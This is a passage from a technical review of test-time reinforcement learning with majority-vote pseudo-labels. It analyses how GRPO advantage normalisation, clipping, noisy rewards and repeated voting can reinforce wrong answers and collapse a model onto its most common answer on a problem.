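Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that subtracting a constant baseline of one half from the raw reward and doubling the result gives the fixed advantages. A constant baseline does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages zero over the model's own responses. With the label held fixed, fixed advantages therefore produce on average twice the update that subtracting the exact mean reward would produce.

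At a vote share of 0.9, the positive push totals 0.9 and the negative push 0.1, but most of the positive push cancels because pushing up everything the model usually says leaves the probabilities roughly where they were. With fixed advantages, the average remaining push is $2f(1-f)$, or 0.18. Normalisation increases it to 0.30. For a 20% vote, normalisation increases it from 0.32 to 0.40. Normalisation therefore strengthens the update by 67% for the 90% vote and by 25% for the 20% vote.

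The label comes from the rollouts, so one response can affect the rewards of the others, which complicates the argument about baselines. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean can then change the direction of training. On average, the update follows the response's own reward minus $1/(G-1)$ times the response's effect on the other rewards. This can seriously distort training with rewards that encourage diverse answers, but they list TTRL's majority reward as a case in which only the step size changes.

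With two possible answers and an odd number of votes, the direction of the update stays the same because one rollout can decide the winner only if the others are evenly split, and then half of the others earn the reward whichever answer wins. With more possible answers, a single vote can change the number of other rollouts that earn the reward by at most one, and only in a near-tie.

None of the three formulas corrects a wrong label. Take the model from the previous section, which gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.45 and the correct answer B with probability 0.30. Suppose for simplicity that the model stores one adjustable score per answer and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, the function that language models use to choose tokens. If A is the label, the average update in a large group is

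$$\Delta_A=0.2475\,c,\qquad \Delta_B=-0.135\,c$$

At this vote share, $c$ is 1 with mean subtraction alone, 2 with fixed advantages and 2.01 with normalisation, so the last two are almost equally strong. All three raise the score of the wrong answer and lower that of the correct one, in the same proportion.

The choice of formula also does not change $\alpha$, which is what Wang and colleagues call the fraction of questions whose most common answer is wrong at the time of the vote. Removing normalisation can still help if it happens to reduce the weight of questions with wrong labels, but updates on those questions still move the model toward wrong answers.

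*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that wherever GRPO with a KL penalty converges, the probability of earning the reward is higher than in the reference model. When the reward comes from an answer key, this means more correct answers. By the same mathematics, a model rewarded for matching a fixed pseudo-label should agree with that label more often, even if the label is wrong.

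The average advantage is a poor guide to how the vote share affects the updates. Normalised advantages average zero in every group by construction, so the near-zero average that Yu and colleagues plotted during TTRL training does not support their conclusion that positive and negative rollouts contributed about equally. With fixed advantages, the average is $2f-1$, which is negative whenever fewer than half of the rollouts match the majority answer.

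In their method, which combines fixed advantages with a selection of rollouts, the average advantage stayed negative throughout training on AIME 2024. They suggest that this limited the early reinforcement of wrong answers. However, adding the same number to every advantage has no effect on average when rollouts are sampled randomly, so any such limit would have to come from the selection, or from clipping and small-sample noise.

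### What happened when normalisation was removed

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the advantages separately from the rest of their method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL and report these scores:

| Advantages | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.8% | 73.0% |
| Changed | 20.6% | 75.0% |

The improvement is one or two more of the 30 problems solved on an average attempt at AIME 2024, and ten more of the 500 on MATH-500. The paper reports one score for each setting, with no range over repeated runs. Its two GRPO scores are identical to those Zuo and colleagues published for TTRL, so they may come from that paper instead of a matched run with the same code.

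The paper describes the change in two ways. In the text, constant values that depend on the label replace the group-relative advantages, which suggests +1 and −1. The table's caption describes removing the normalisation, which could also mean advantages of $1-f$ and $-f$. The average update has essentially the same direction in both cases, but its strength differs by about a factor of two. The AdamW optimiser used in the paper largely cancels this constant factor, because it adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The two versions still differ in a unanimous group, where subtracting the mean makes every advantage zero, while fixed advantages give every rollout +1.

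A second comparison in the same paper changes the advantages after a filter has chosen the rollouts. The filter picks up to 16 rollouts that match the label and fills the remaining places, out of 32, with the rarest answers. Switching from normalised to fixed advantages then had these effects:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 → 20.2 | 46.9 → 46.3 | 74.1 → 74.6 |
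| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 → 10.0 | 41.3 → 42.2 | 72.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 → 13.3 | 38.4 → 38.5 | 64.4 → 67.4 |

Three of the nine scores rose by about three points, and the others changed by less than one. The two larger gains on AIME 2024 each correspond to about one problem.

The filter also limits what this comparison can test. If the winner gets between 16 and 48 of the 64 votes, the filter keeps 16 matching rollouts and 16 others. Normalisation then also gives them +1 and −1, so the two methods produce the same update. They differ only when the winner's vote share is below 25% or above 75%. The scores don't separate these two ranges, so the gains could come from weaker updates on nearly unanimous questions as easily as from weaker updates on doubtful ones.

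An experiment would need to make the same change with correct labels to show that normalisation does particular harm when labels are wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes closest, though with a different model and benchmark. It trained a model of about a billion parameters for 80 steps on GSM8K, using an answer key. Dropping the standard deviation, along with an adjustment for response length, gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs, so the division seems to have mattered little there. This result is compatible with Yu and colleagues' explanation but too indirect to confirm it.

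### Clipping and small groups

Clipping matters only when training takes several steps on the same batch, because at the first step the probabilities have not changed since sampling. On later steps, a rollout with a large advantage reaches the clipping limit sooner.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, clipping does not change where training can settle, because the average clipped update leaves a model unchanged exactly when the average unclipped update does. They also ran simulations with rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution. Clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, but every run ended in the same place as it did without clipping.

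Taking several update steps on the same batch of sampled rollouts had a small effect of its own, because later steps fit the batch's random variation. This concentrated probability on fewer answers under every method tested. The absolute changes in the answers' probabilities added up to at most 0.025 with four steps per batch and 0.074 with eight.

The formulas for a whole group also need a correction when groups are small, because the vote share varies from one group to the next. If the model gives the label with probability $f$, Bay and Yearick find that the average normalised push is roughly $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ times

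$$1-\frac{1}{8Gf(1-f)}$$

With 32 rollouts this factor is 0.98 at $f=0.2$ and 0.96 at $f=0.9$, so the earlier figures hardly change. The approximation fails when the vote is nearly unanimous. At $f=0.98$, 52% of groups of 32 are unanimous, and these produce no update once the mean is subtracted. Nearly unanimous questions therefore get a smaller boost than the large one the formula predicts.

Fixed advantages still update the model on unanimous groups, which can help a lot when the labels are correct. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with an answer key and only four rollouts per question. Accuracy reached 73.8% with fixed advantages but only 28.4% with normalised ones, barely above the 25.5% before training. In one normalised run, 69% of the groups were unanimous, and the model learned nothing from them. With eight rollouts, the accuracies were closer, at 85.8% with fixed advantages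 and 81.7% with normalised ones.

Majority voting is unlikely to benefit in the same way. In that run, most of the unanimous groups (55% of all groups) contained only wrong answers, and fixed advantages would have pushed the model away from those answers. When the same rollouts are used for both voting and training, at least one always matches the label, so the rewards in a group can't all be zero. Every rollout in a unanimous group therefore matches the label, and fixed advantages reinforce an answer that the model has just given every time.

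### A bias that points the other way

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds almost the opposite problem on hard questions. It compares each advantage with the value it would have if it were calculated from the model's true success rate $p$. When only the mean is subtracted, that value is $1-p$ for a correct response and $-p$ for a wrong one. The comparison covers only groups that contain both right and wrong responses, since unanimous groups produce no update.

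Suppose the model solves a problem 10% of the time and the group has eight rollouts. About 43% of groups contain no correct response and are excluded from the comparison. In the remaining groups, the average success rate is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high. A correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the 0.90 that the true success rate would give, and a wrong response gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. Over all groups, including the unanimous ones, the baseline's average error is zero.

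The shortfall for correct responses arises because each rollout's reward is included in the mean that the program subtracts from it. Bay and Yearick show that this makes every advantage $(G-1)/G$ times what it would be if the baseline came only from the other rollouts. With eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, and 7/8 of 0.90 is 0.79. Because the factor is the same for every rollout, a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. Leaving out the unanimous groups causes the excess penalty on wrong responses, but not this shortfall.

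Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the difference. With the true success rate of 0.1, the normalised advantage of a correct response would be 0.9/0.3, or 3. A group of eight gives at most about 2.65, when only one response is correct.

Yang and colleagues therefore say that updates toward correct answers to hard problems are too small, while Yu and colleagues say that when the vote is weak, updates toward answers that match the majority are too large. These claims are compatible because they judge the size of an update by different standards. Yang and colleagues assume that the rewards are correct and ask whether a small group estimates the advantage accurately. Yu and colleagues ask whether the label is reliable enough to justify the advantage, which even a perfect estimate of the vote share wouldn't show.

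The remedies conflict. Yang and colleagues propose giving more weight to hard problems, but in majority-vote training a problem appears hard when few rollouts earn the reward, which means the vote was weak. The extra weight would therefore strengthen the updates that Yu and colleagues want to restrain.

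## Why a mostly accurate reward can still reinforce a wrong answer

Every way of computing the advantage pushes a model towards a wrong label as readily as a right one. Yet TTRL more than tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 with labels that were mostly wrong at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing label accuracy from reward accuracy.

### The lucky-hit argument

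In the group-of-eight example, the stray C rollout correctly got a reward of 0 even when the label was wrong. This kind of "lucky hit" happens whenever a wrong answer differs from a wrong label.

At the start of training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The untrained model's answers were scattered. The most common one made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so when a label was wrong, few rollouts matched it and were rewarded by mistake. Zuo and colleagues point out that, paradoxically, a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more varied. Label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% during training, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

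They also argue that reinforcement learning tolerates some inaccuracy, because rewards mainly give exploration a rough direction, and that the labels improve along with the model. The results partly support this, since a single response from the trained model was right more often (40.2%) than the initial labels were (37%).

### Counting pushes instead of rewards

Reward accuracy counts every reward equally, but rewards don't contribute equally to the update. The positive and negative weights in a group have equal totals, so the rollouts that match the label get half of the absolute weight, however few they are. If the label is wrong, that half reinforces the wrong answer.

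Take a question on which the wrong label has a vote share of 16.6% and the correct answer has 5%:

| Rollouts | Share of group | Reward | Reward accurate? | Normalised advantage | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer used as the label | 16.6% | 1 | No | +2.24 | 50% |
| Correct answer | 5.0% | 0 | No | −0.45 | 3% |
| Other wrong answers | 78.4% | 0 | Yes | −0.45 | 47% |

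About 78% of the rewards are accurate, yet every positive push goes to a wrong answer, and the correct rollouts are pushed down. The accurate rewards carry 47% of the weight. More generally, if $f$ is the vote share of a wrong label and $c$ the share of correct rollouts, accurate rewards carry

$$\frac12-\frac{c}{2(1-f)}$$

of the weight. This is never more than half, even when reward accuracy is close to 100%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives the same shares.

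Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 16 rollouts for a question are wrong and only two of them agree. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other 14 get 0, so 87.5% of the rewards are accurate, but the only positive rewards go to a wrong answer.

The AIME figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the positive push went to correct answers across the whole benchmark. If 63% of the labels and 8% of the rewards were wrong, then about 13% of the rollouts on the wrongly labelled questions got the wrong reward. If nearly all of these rollouts matched the label, the wrong labels had an average vote share of about 13%, and the right ones must have had about 23% to bring the overall average to 16.6%. Assuming the vote share was uniform within each of the two sets of questions, about 43% of the positive push under group normalisation went to correct answers, which is far below the reward accuracy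 of 92% and not much above the label accuracy of 37%.

### Where the probability goes

One might still hope that the lucky hits help indirectly. They push down wrong answers, and the probability taken from those answers has to go somewhere. The simplified model from the previous section, with one adjustable score per answer, shows where. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers other than the label. For a small update with only the mean subtracted, the proportional change in the correct answer's probability is a positive constant times

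$$f\,\big[S-c-f(1-f)\big]$$

If the wrong label is the modal answer, no other answer has a probability above $f$, so $S$ is at most $f(1-f)$ and the expression is negative. The same reasoning applies to every other answer that isn't the label, so only the label's probability rises, by the total that the others lose.

The correct answer loses probability more slowly when the wrong answers are scattered. If the other wrong answers in the table have about 1% each and advantages are normalised, the correct answer's probability falls, in proportional terms, about a fifth as fast as in the earlier example, where the wrong answer had 45% and the correct one 30%.

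A real model doesn't keep a separate score for each answer, so an update that discourages rambling or unfinished responses on one question could help on others, even if the label was wrong. The lucky hits may improve the model in this way, but reward accuracy doesn't measure that improvement.

### Random errors

The claim that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong rewards is well supported for random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, calls an error random if its chance depends on nothing about the question or response except whether the response is correct.

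Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied errors of this kind. Let TPR be the probability that a correct response earns the reward and FPR the probability that a wrong one does. Their theory depends on the difference,

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

With random errors, the expected reward is FPR for a wrong response and FPR + $J$ for a correct one. The baseline removes the shared FPR, which leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$. A mistaken reward may favour one wrong answer now and another later, so the mistakes largely average out over many updates. If $J$ is positive, the model improves, though more slowly; at $J=0.5$ it needs roughly twice as many steps. If $J$ is zero, the model makes no systematic progress, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards showed the predicted reversal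 at $J=0$.

For majority voting, $J$ has to be calculated separately for each question, because pooling questions can hide a negative value. When the label is right, $J=1$. When it is wrong, correct responses get no reward, so TPR is 0 and $J$ is $-f/(1-c)$, or about −0.17 in the example above. Pooling that question with one whose label is right and has a 40% vote share gives a $J$ of about +0.78.

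A negative $J$ on some questions does not necessarily ruin the whole run. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. More importantly, these reversals were unrelated to which answers the model already favored, whereas majority voting errs on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

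### Errors that follow the model's preferences

Repetition doesn't cancel errors of this second kind, because the same wrong answer is rewarded each time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes from experiments with deliberately planted errors that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ reliably predicts how systematic errors affect training. In one test, wrongly rewarding responses that contained the word "python" left the model with a pass@1 of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in performance in these experiments depended on how much the planted feature raised a response's chance of a reward, multiplied by how often the model initially produced that feature. A model may never produce a response that exploits a rare loophole, but in majority voting the rewarded error is, by construction, the answer the model produced most often.

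The closest test of this used a dataset from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which labelled training questions by majority vote with the untrained model and kept only those with a wrong label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked the labels made with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 16.4% were in fact correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had marked an equivalent expression as wrong. Removing the correctly labelled questions left 12,769.

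Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on the remaining wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, 10 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, since it was rewarded for answers it already tended to give. They call this a "confirmation bias loop". With one attempt per question, the trained model beat the untrained one, but with several attempts it did worse, by up to 6.1 points. This pattern is consistent with training having made correct minority answers rarer.

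Changing the algorithm helped little when half of the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and none gained more than two points on all benchmarks at once. One alternative corrects the update for a known rate of random errors, but it failed even when given the true rate. The labels stayed fixed, so the experiment does not capture any improvement that repeated voting might bring.

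Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, which worked much worse and left the model below its starting point. The reward errors from these labels aren't random, because a correct rollout almost never matches one. A group with no match produces no update from the rewards. If one rollout in a group of 16 matches by accident, it gets an advantage of about +3.9. Nearly all the positive advantages therefore go to wrong answers, which probably explains the decline.

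### Why wrong labels can still raise scores

Shao and colleagues reported something that seems to contradict all this. On MATH-500, training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by nearly as much with wrong labels as with correct ones:

| Reward | Kind of error | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | None intended | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | Wrong on some questions, following its preferences | 27.1 |
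| Wrong majority answers only | Follows its preferences | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | Random, with $J=0$ | 21.4 |

*Gains from a starting accuracy of 49.4%, from Shao and colleagues.*

Rewards assigned by coin flip can't have taught the model any mathematics. The explanation also can't be that most rewarded responses were correct. As Shao and colleagues note, advantages average zero, so if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too.

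Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its responses worked through the problem in Python code, which it could not run. Those responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. After training on spurious rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its responses. In a later version of the paper, they attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this mechanism and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

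Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels also helped because many were close to the correct answer and so rewarded mostly sound reasoning. The reward also encourages good formatting, because a response must state a readable answer to match any label. Zhu and Kang's results favour the formatting explanation, since training on labels verified to be wrong worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required box.

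*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains from random or wrong rewards to the benchmark used to measure them. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. When Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards and wrong majority labels gave at most small, unstable gains that faded on longer calculations.

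These explanations can all be partly true. Under each of them, a model can score higher overall while its rewards favour wrong answers, so a rising benchmark score doesn't show that the wrong labels were harmless. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

### What survives of the defence

The lucky-hit argument is partly right. Each wrong label does less damage when the mistakes are scattered, and the labels can improve as training on some questions helps the model with others.

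But scatter gives less protection as the answers converge. Zuo and colleagues' figures suggest how much less. If half of the labels were right when 75% of the rewards were, then half of the rollouts on wrongly labelled questions got the wrong reward, up from about 13% at the start. Once every group is unanimous, every rollout on a wrongly labelled question gets the wrong reward, so reward accuracy equals label accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run by He and colleagues in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

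Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report reward accuracy as well as label accuracy. A more direct measure of the harm would be the share of positive advantage weight that goes to correct answers. Under group normalisation, this share equals label accuracy with each question weighted by $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so lucky hits cannot inflate it. Researchers could also track how often the model gives the correct answer to questions whose label is wrong. Both measurements need an answer key, which exists for benchmarks such as AIME even though the training doesn't use it.

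## What repeated updates do to a single problem

TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so each update changes the model that produces the next votes. When training uses only one problem, we can follow this feedback by treating the model as a set of probabilities, one for each final answer. Sharpening is the movement of probability towards answers that are already more likely. Its end state is collapse, in which one answer has nearly all the probability. In this section, collapse means collapse on one problem, which doesn't require the model to give the same answer to every problem.

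### Two answers and three votes

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) works out the smallest case, a problem with two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$, the only number it stores, is the score of A minus the score of B. At each step the model samples three answers, and every sample that agrees with the majority gets a reward of 1.

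The calculation is easiest for REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, which uses the raw reward as the advantage. A rewarded A sample then pushes $z$ up by $1-p$, and a rewarded B sample pushes it down by $p$. An A sample misses the reward only if both of the other samples are B, so it earns the reward with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. By the same reasoning, a B sample earns it with probability $1-p^2$. The average update to $z$, for a step of size 1, is therefore

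$$F=p(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]-(1-p)p\big[1-p^2\big]=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

$F$ is positive when A is ahead, negative when B is ahead, and zero at $p=\tfrac12$, so the average update always favours the current leader. $F$ is about 0.025 when A has 55% of the probability, peaks at 0.096 near 79%, and falls to 0.01 at 99%, when B has almost vanished.

An even split is unstable. $F$ is zero there because wins for A and wins for B cancel on average, but each vote still has a winner and moves the model. If the program subtracts the mean reward, every two-to-one vote moves $z$ by 2/9 in the winner's direction, whatever $p$ is. A few chance wins for one answer then make its next win more likely.

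Subtracting the mean gives an average update of $\tfrac23F$, and GRPO gives $\sqrt2\,F$. With three samples, the choice between these methods therefore changes only the size of the average update, and so the speed of sharpening. However, the update comes from different groups. Under REINFORCE, the two-to-one votes cancel on average, so unanimous groups supply all of $F$. Subtracting the mean removes the contribution of unanimous groups and leaves the whole update to the two-to-one votes.

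With larger groups, the three averages no longer have the same shape, but they all still point towards the leader. More votes also make the average update larger on nearly undecided problems, because a larger vote picks the leader more reliably. At $p=0.55$, the REINFORCE update is 0.025 with three votes and approaches 0.25 as the number of votes grows.

### The running example over ten steps

When there are more than two answers, the losers don't all lose at the same rate. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, write the average change in the score of answer $i$ as

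$$V_i=p_i\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $R_i$ its reward and $\bar R$ the average reward over the model's answers.

In the earlier example, the model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.45, the correct answer B with probability 0.30 and each of 25 other wrong answers with probability 0.01. If A is the label, one step of size 1 raises A's score by 0.2475 and lowers B's by 0.135, the changes given earlier for mean subtraction. The step lowers each rare answer's score by only 0.0045 (0.01 × 0.45).

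To turn these changes into probabilities, we multiply each old probability by the exponential of its score change. This gives 0.576 for A, 0.262 for B and 0.249 for the rare answers together. We then divide each number by their total, 1.087, to get new probabilities of about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.23.

B loses almost six percentage points, while the 25 rare answers together lose about two, even though they started with nearly as much probability as B. The update lowers an answer's score each time it appears among the rollouts. B appears thirty times as often as any single rare answer, so its score falls thirty times as far. Almost all of the rare answers' loss comes from the final division, which reduces every answer's probability by the same 8%.

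B's loss does not depend on its being correct. If one wrong answer had held the whole 0.25, it would have lost about four points. The update takes the most probability from the label's strongest rival, which on many wrongly labelled questions is the correct answer.

If A keeps winning the vote, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Steps | Wrong answer A | Correct answer B | 25 rare answers together | Chance that 16 rollouts include B |
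|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 48% |

*Real updates are usually much smaller than a step of size 1, so the same changes take more of them.*

After ten steps of voting, more than half of all groups of 16 contain no correct rollout. The damage also becomes harder to undo. Replacing the vote with an answer key at the start would have raised B's score by 0.21 in the first step. Making the same change after ten steps would raise it by only 0.04 per step on average, and a group with no B rollout would produce no update at all.

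### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove where this process ends for any number of answers. They start from the objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the label stayed fixed and training reached the exact optimum, the probability of every response ending in the label would grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to all other responses. A label with probability $p$ would then have probability

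$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Actual training makes one update, which goes only part of the way to $p^*$, and then takes a new vote. The theorem makes two assumptions about this loop:

1. The same answer wins the vote at every step.
2. Every update raises that answer's probability.

The proof concludes that the winner's probability converges to 1 and every other answer's probability goes to 0. Responses that reach the winning answer keep their original relative probabilities, so in theory the model can still reach it by different lines of reasoning. The proof does not depend on whether the winner is correct.

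The second assumption is too weak as the theorem states it. A probability that went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on would rise at every step without ever passing 0.7. The proof in the appendix relies on the stronger condition that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to $p^*$. Under that condition, the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem gives this factor as $e^{-1/\beta}$, but that value applies only if every update reaches the optimum.

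The simple model with one score per answer doesn't meet the stronger condition. As $p$ approaches 1, Ding's $F$ is roughly $1-p$, and a given change in score moves the probability less and less. Repeated updates still lead to collapse, with the leading answer's probability approaching 1, but more slowly than when the stronger condition holds. The probability left for other answers falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

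The assumption that the winner never changes depends on how many answers are sampled for each vote. In the running example, B outvotes A in about 8% of groups of 64 and 24% of groups of 16. If B becomes the label, one step of size 1 lowers A's probability from 0.45 to 0.39 and raises B's from 0.30 to 0.37. A second such step would put B ahead. A few unusual early votes can therefore turn the runner-up into the leader, whichever of the two is correct. Smaller steps make this less likely because one unusual vote then has less effect on the next. He and colleagues say that the assumption holds for sufficiently large groups, but they used eight rollouts by default.

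Hwang and Hwang reach a similar conclusion without assuming a stable winner. They study a smoother reward, equal to the probability that another sample would give the same answer, and add a pull towards equal probabilities for all answers. If the pull is weak enough, the answer that was most common at first comes to dominate from almost every starting point. Their proof follows average updates, so it doesn't account for votes that a less common answer wins by chance.

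### Fixed and moving references

In the theorem of He and colleagues, each round uses the current model as the reference for the KL penalty, so the shifts accumulate. Training programs often keep the original model as the reference instead. *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), a paper about vision-language models that generate their own practice problems, analyses this case for a single question.

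With $\beta=1$ in the running example, one exact optimisation raises the probability of A from 0.45 to 0.69 and lowers that of B from 0.30 to 0.17. If the reference is then reset to the updated model after each round, the next rounds raise A to 0.86, then 0.94, and eventually toward 1. If the reference stays at the original model and A wins again, the second round has the same objective as the first, so A stays at 0.69 and the model doesn't change any further.

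For a fixed reference, with $p_0$ for the original probabilities, the correct answer ends at

$$p(B)=\frac{p_0(B)}{1+p_0(A)\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)}$$

This is always below $p_0(B)$. Kaya and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority can still suppress the correct answer when the reference is fixed, but that repeating the optimisation does not by itself cause a collapse.

How much protection this offers depends on $\beta$, and $\beta=1$ is a very strong penalty. With the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the single shift would leave all the answers other than A with less than one ten-billionth of the probability. Hwang and Hwang give TTRL's coefficient as 0.001, which is an even weaker penalty. At these settings the fixed reference still sets a stopping point, but the policy has collapsed onto A by the time it gets there.

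The result also requires rewards without group normalisation. Kaya and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. The standard deviation shrinks as the rollouts agree more, which weakens the penalty. With normalisation, large groups and $\beta=1$, repeated exact optimisation would take A to 0.86, 0.94, 0.98 and higher, even with a fixed reference. With $\beta=2$, A would settle at about 0.71.

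Kaya and colleagues also prove that the initially most common answer stays the most common under a fixed reference, as long as the rewards reflect the model's exact probabilities. For votes with $N$ rollouts, they bound the chance that it changes within $T$ rounds by

$$T\,(M-1)\,e^{-N\delta^2/2}$$

where $M$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the initial lead over the runner-up. An answer that starts far ahead is safe. With a starting probability of at least 75% and 32 rollouts per round, a related bound gives it at least a 98% chance of staying in front for ten rounds. The running example has a lead of only 0.15 and 27 possible answers, and there it would take about 760 rollouts per round to bring the bound below 5%. The bound is cautious, so the true risk at smaller sizes is lower, but it leaves room for reversals when the vote is close.

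These results imply that training on one isolated problem can bring single responses closer to the model's most common answer, but can't replace that answer with a better one except through lucky votes. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models beat their own initial majority vote. Under this theory, such gains must come from lucky votes or from training on other problems that share the same parameters. Kaya and colleagues note that their result does not cover shared parameters, and that their exact updates idealise the clipped ones used in practice.

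### Experiments on one problem at a time

He et al. checked the theorem's assumptions with a real majority vote. They chose four MATH-500 problems at random and trained on each separately for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per vote.

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7% | 39.4% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| 187 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
| 262 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
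| 122 | 11.3% | 33.6% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

*Share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, from He and colleagues.*

On all four problems, the same answer remained the most common throughout, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. None of these answers started with more than about 15% of the rollouts, so an answer can come to dominate a problem even if it starts out unlikely, as long as the others are less likely. The shares grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as they would in a softmax model.

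By step 50, answers other than the winner had declined further than the simple model predicts. An inverse decline fitted to steps 20 and 25 would leave 1% to 3% of rollouts with those answers, but the measured figures were 0.2% to 1.5%. Optimisers that rescale their steps could explain the difference. With 1,024 rollouts, sampling error is much smaller than in ordinary training, so the experiment tests the theorem under conditions where a stable winner is most likely.

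In a larger experiment, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts at a time, and tracked whether greedy decoding gave the correct answer. On 22 problems, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

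This experiment used an entropy-based reward instead of a majority vote. The reward was higher for responses whose tokens had higher probability under the model, so a rollout could earn a high reward without agreeing with any other. The results support the broader claim that rewarding a model's confidence makes its already likely responses more likely, but they are only indirect evidence about voting.

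The three changes are also consistent with sharpening, because the answer from greedy decoding may not be the one that earns the most reward. On the two problems that became correct, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct during training. On the problem that became wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect answers.

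### Correct answers that disappear from the samples

Direct measurements of correct answers disappearing under a majority vote come from models trained on many problems together. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems during TTRL with 64 votes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, they report that the correct answer's share of samples fell from 41.1% while the labels were still changing often to 3.3% once the labels had settled. These figures must describe the problems that went wrong, because overall pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

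On the problems that lost accuracy or were always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues selected these problems partly by how they ended, so the low final rate was expected. The high initial rate is more informative because it means the vote was often right before the model lost the correct answer.

The theory for a single problem doesn't easily explain this. When the correct answer is ahead, the average update should strengthen it, and with 64 votes, chance is likely to change the majority only when the lead is small. Updates from other problems may have changed the probabilities of these answers. The measurements therefore show that TTRL can remove correct answers from the samples, but they don't show that the feedback on one problem is the cause.

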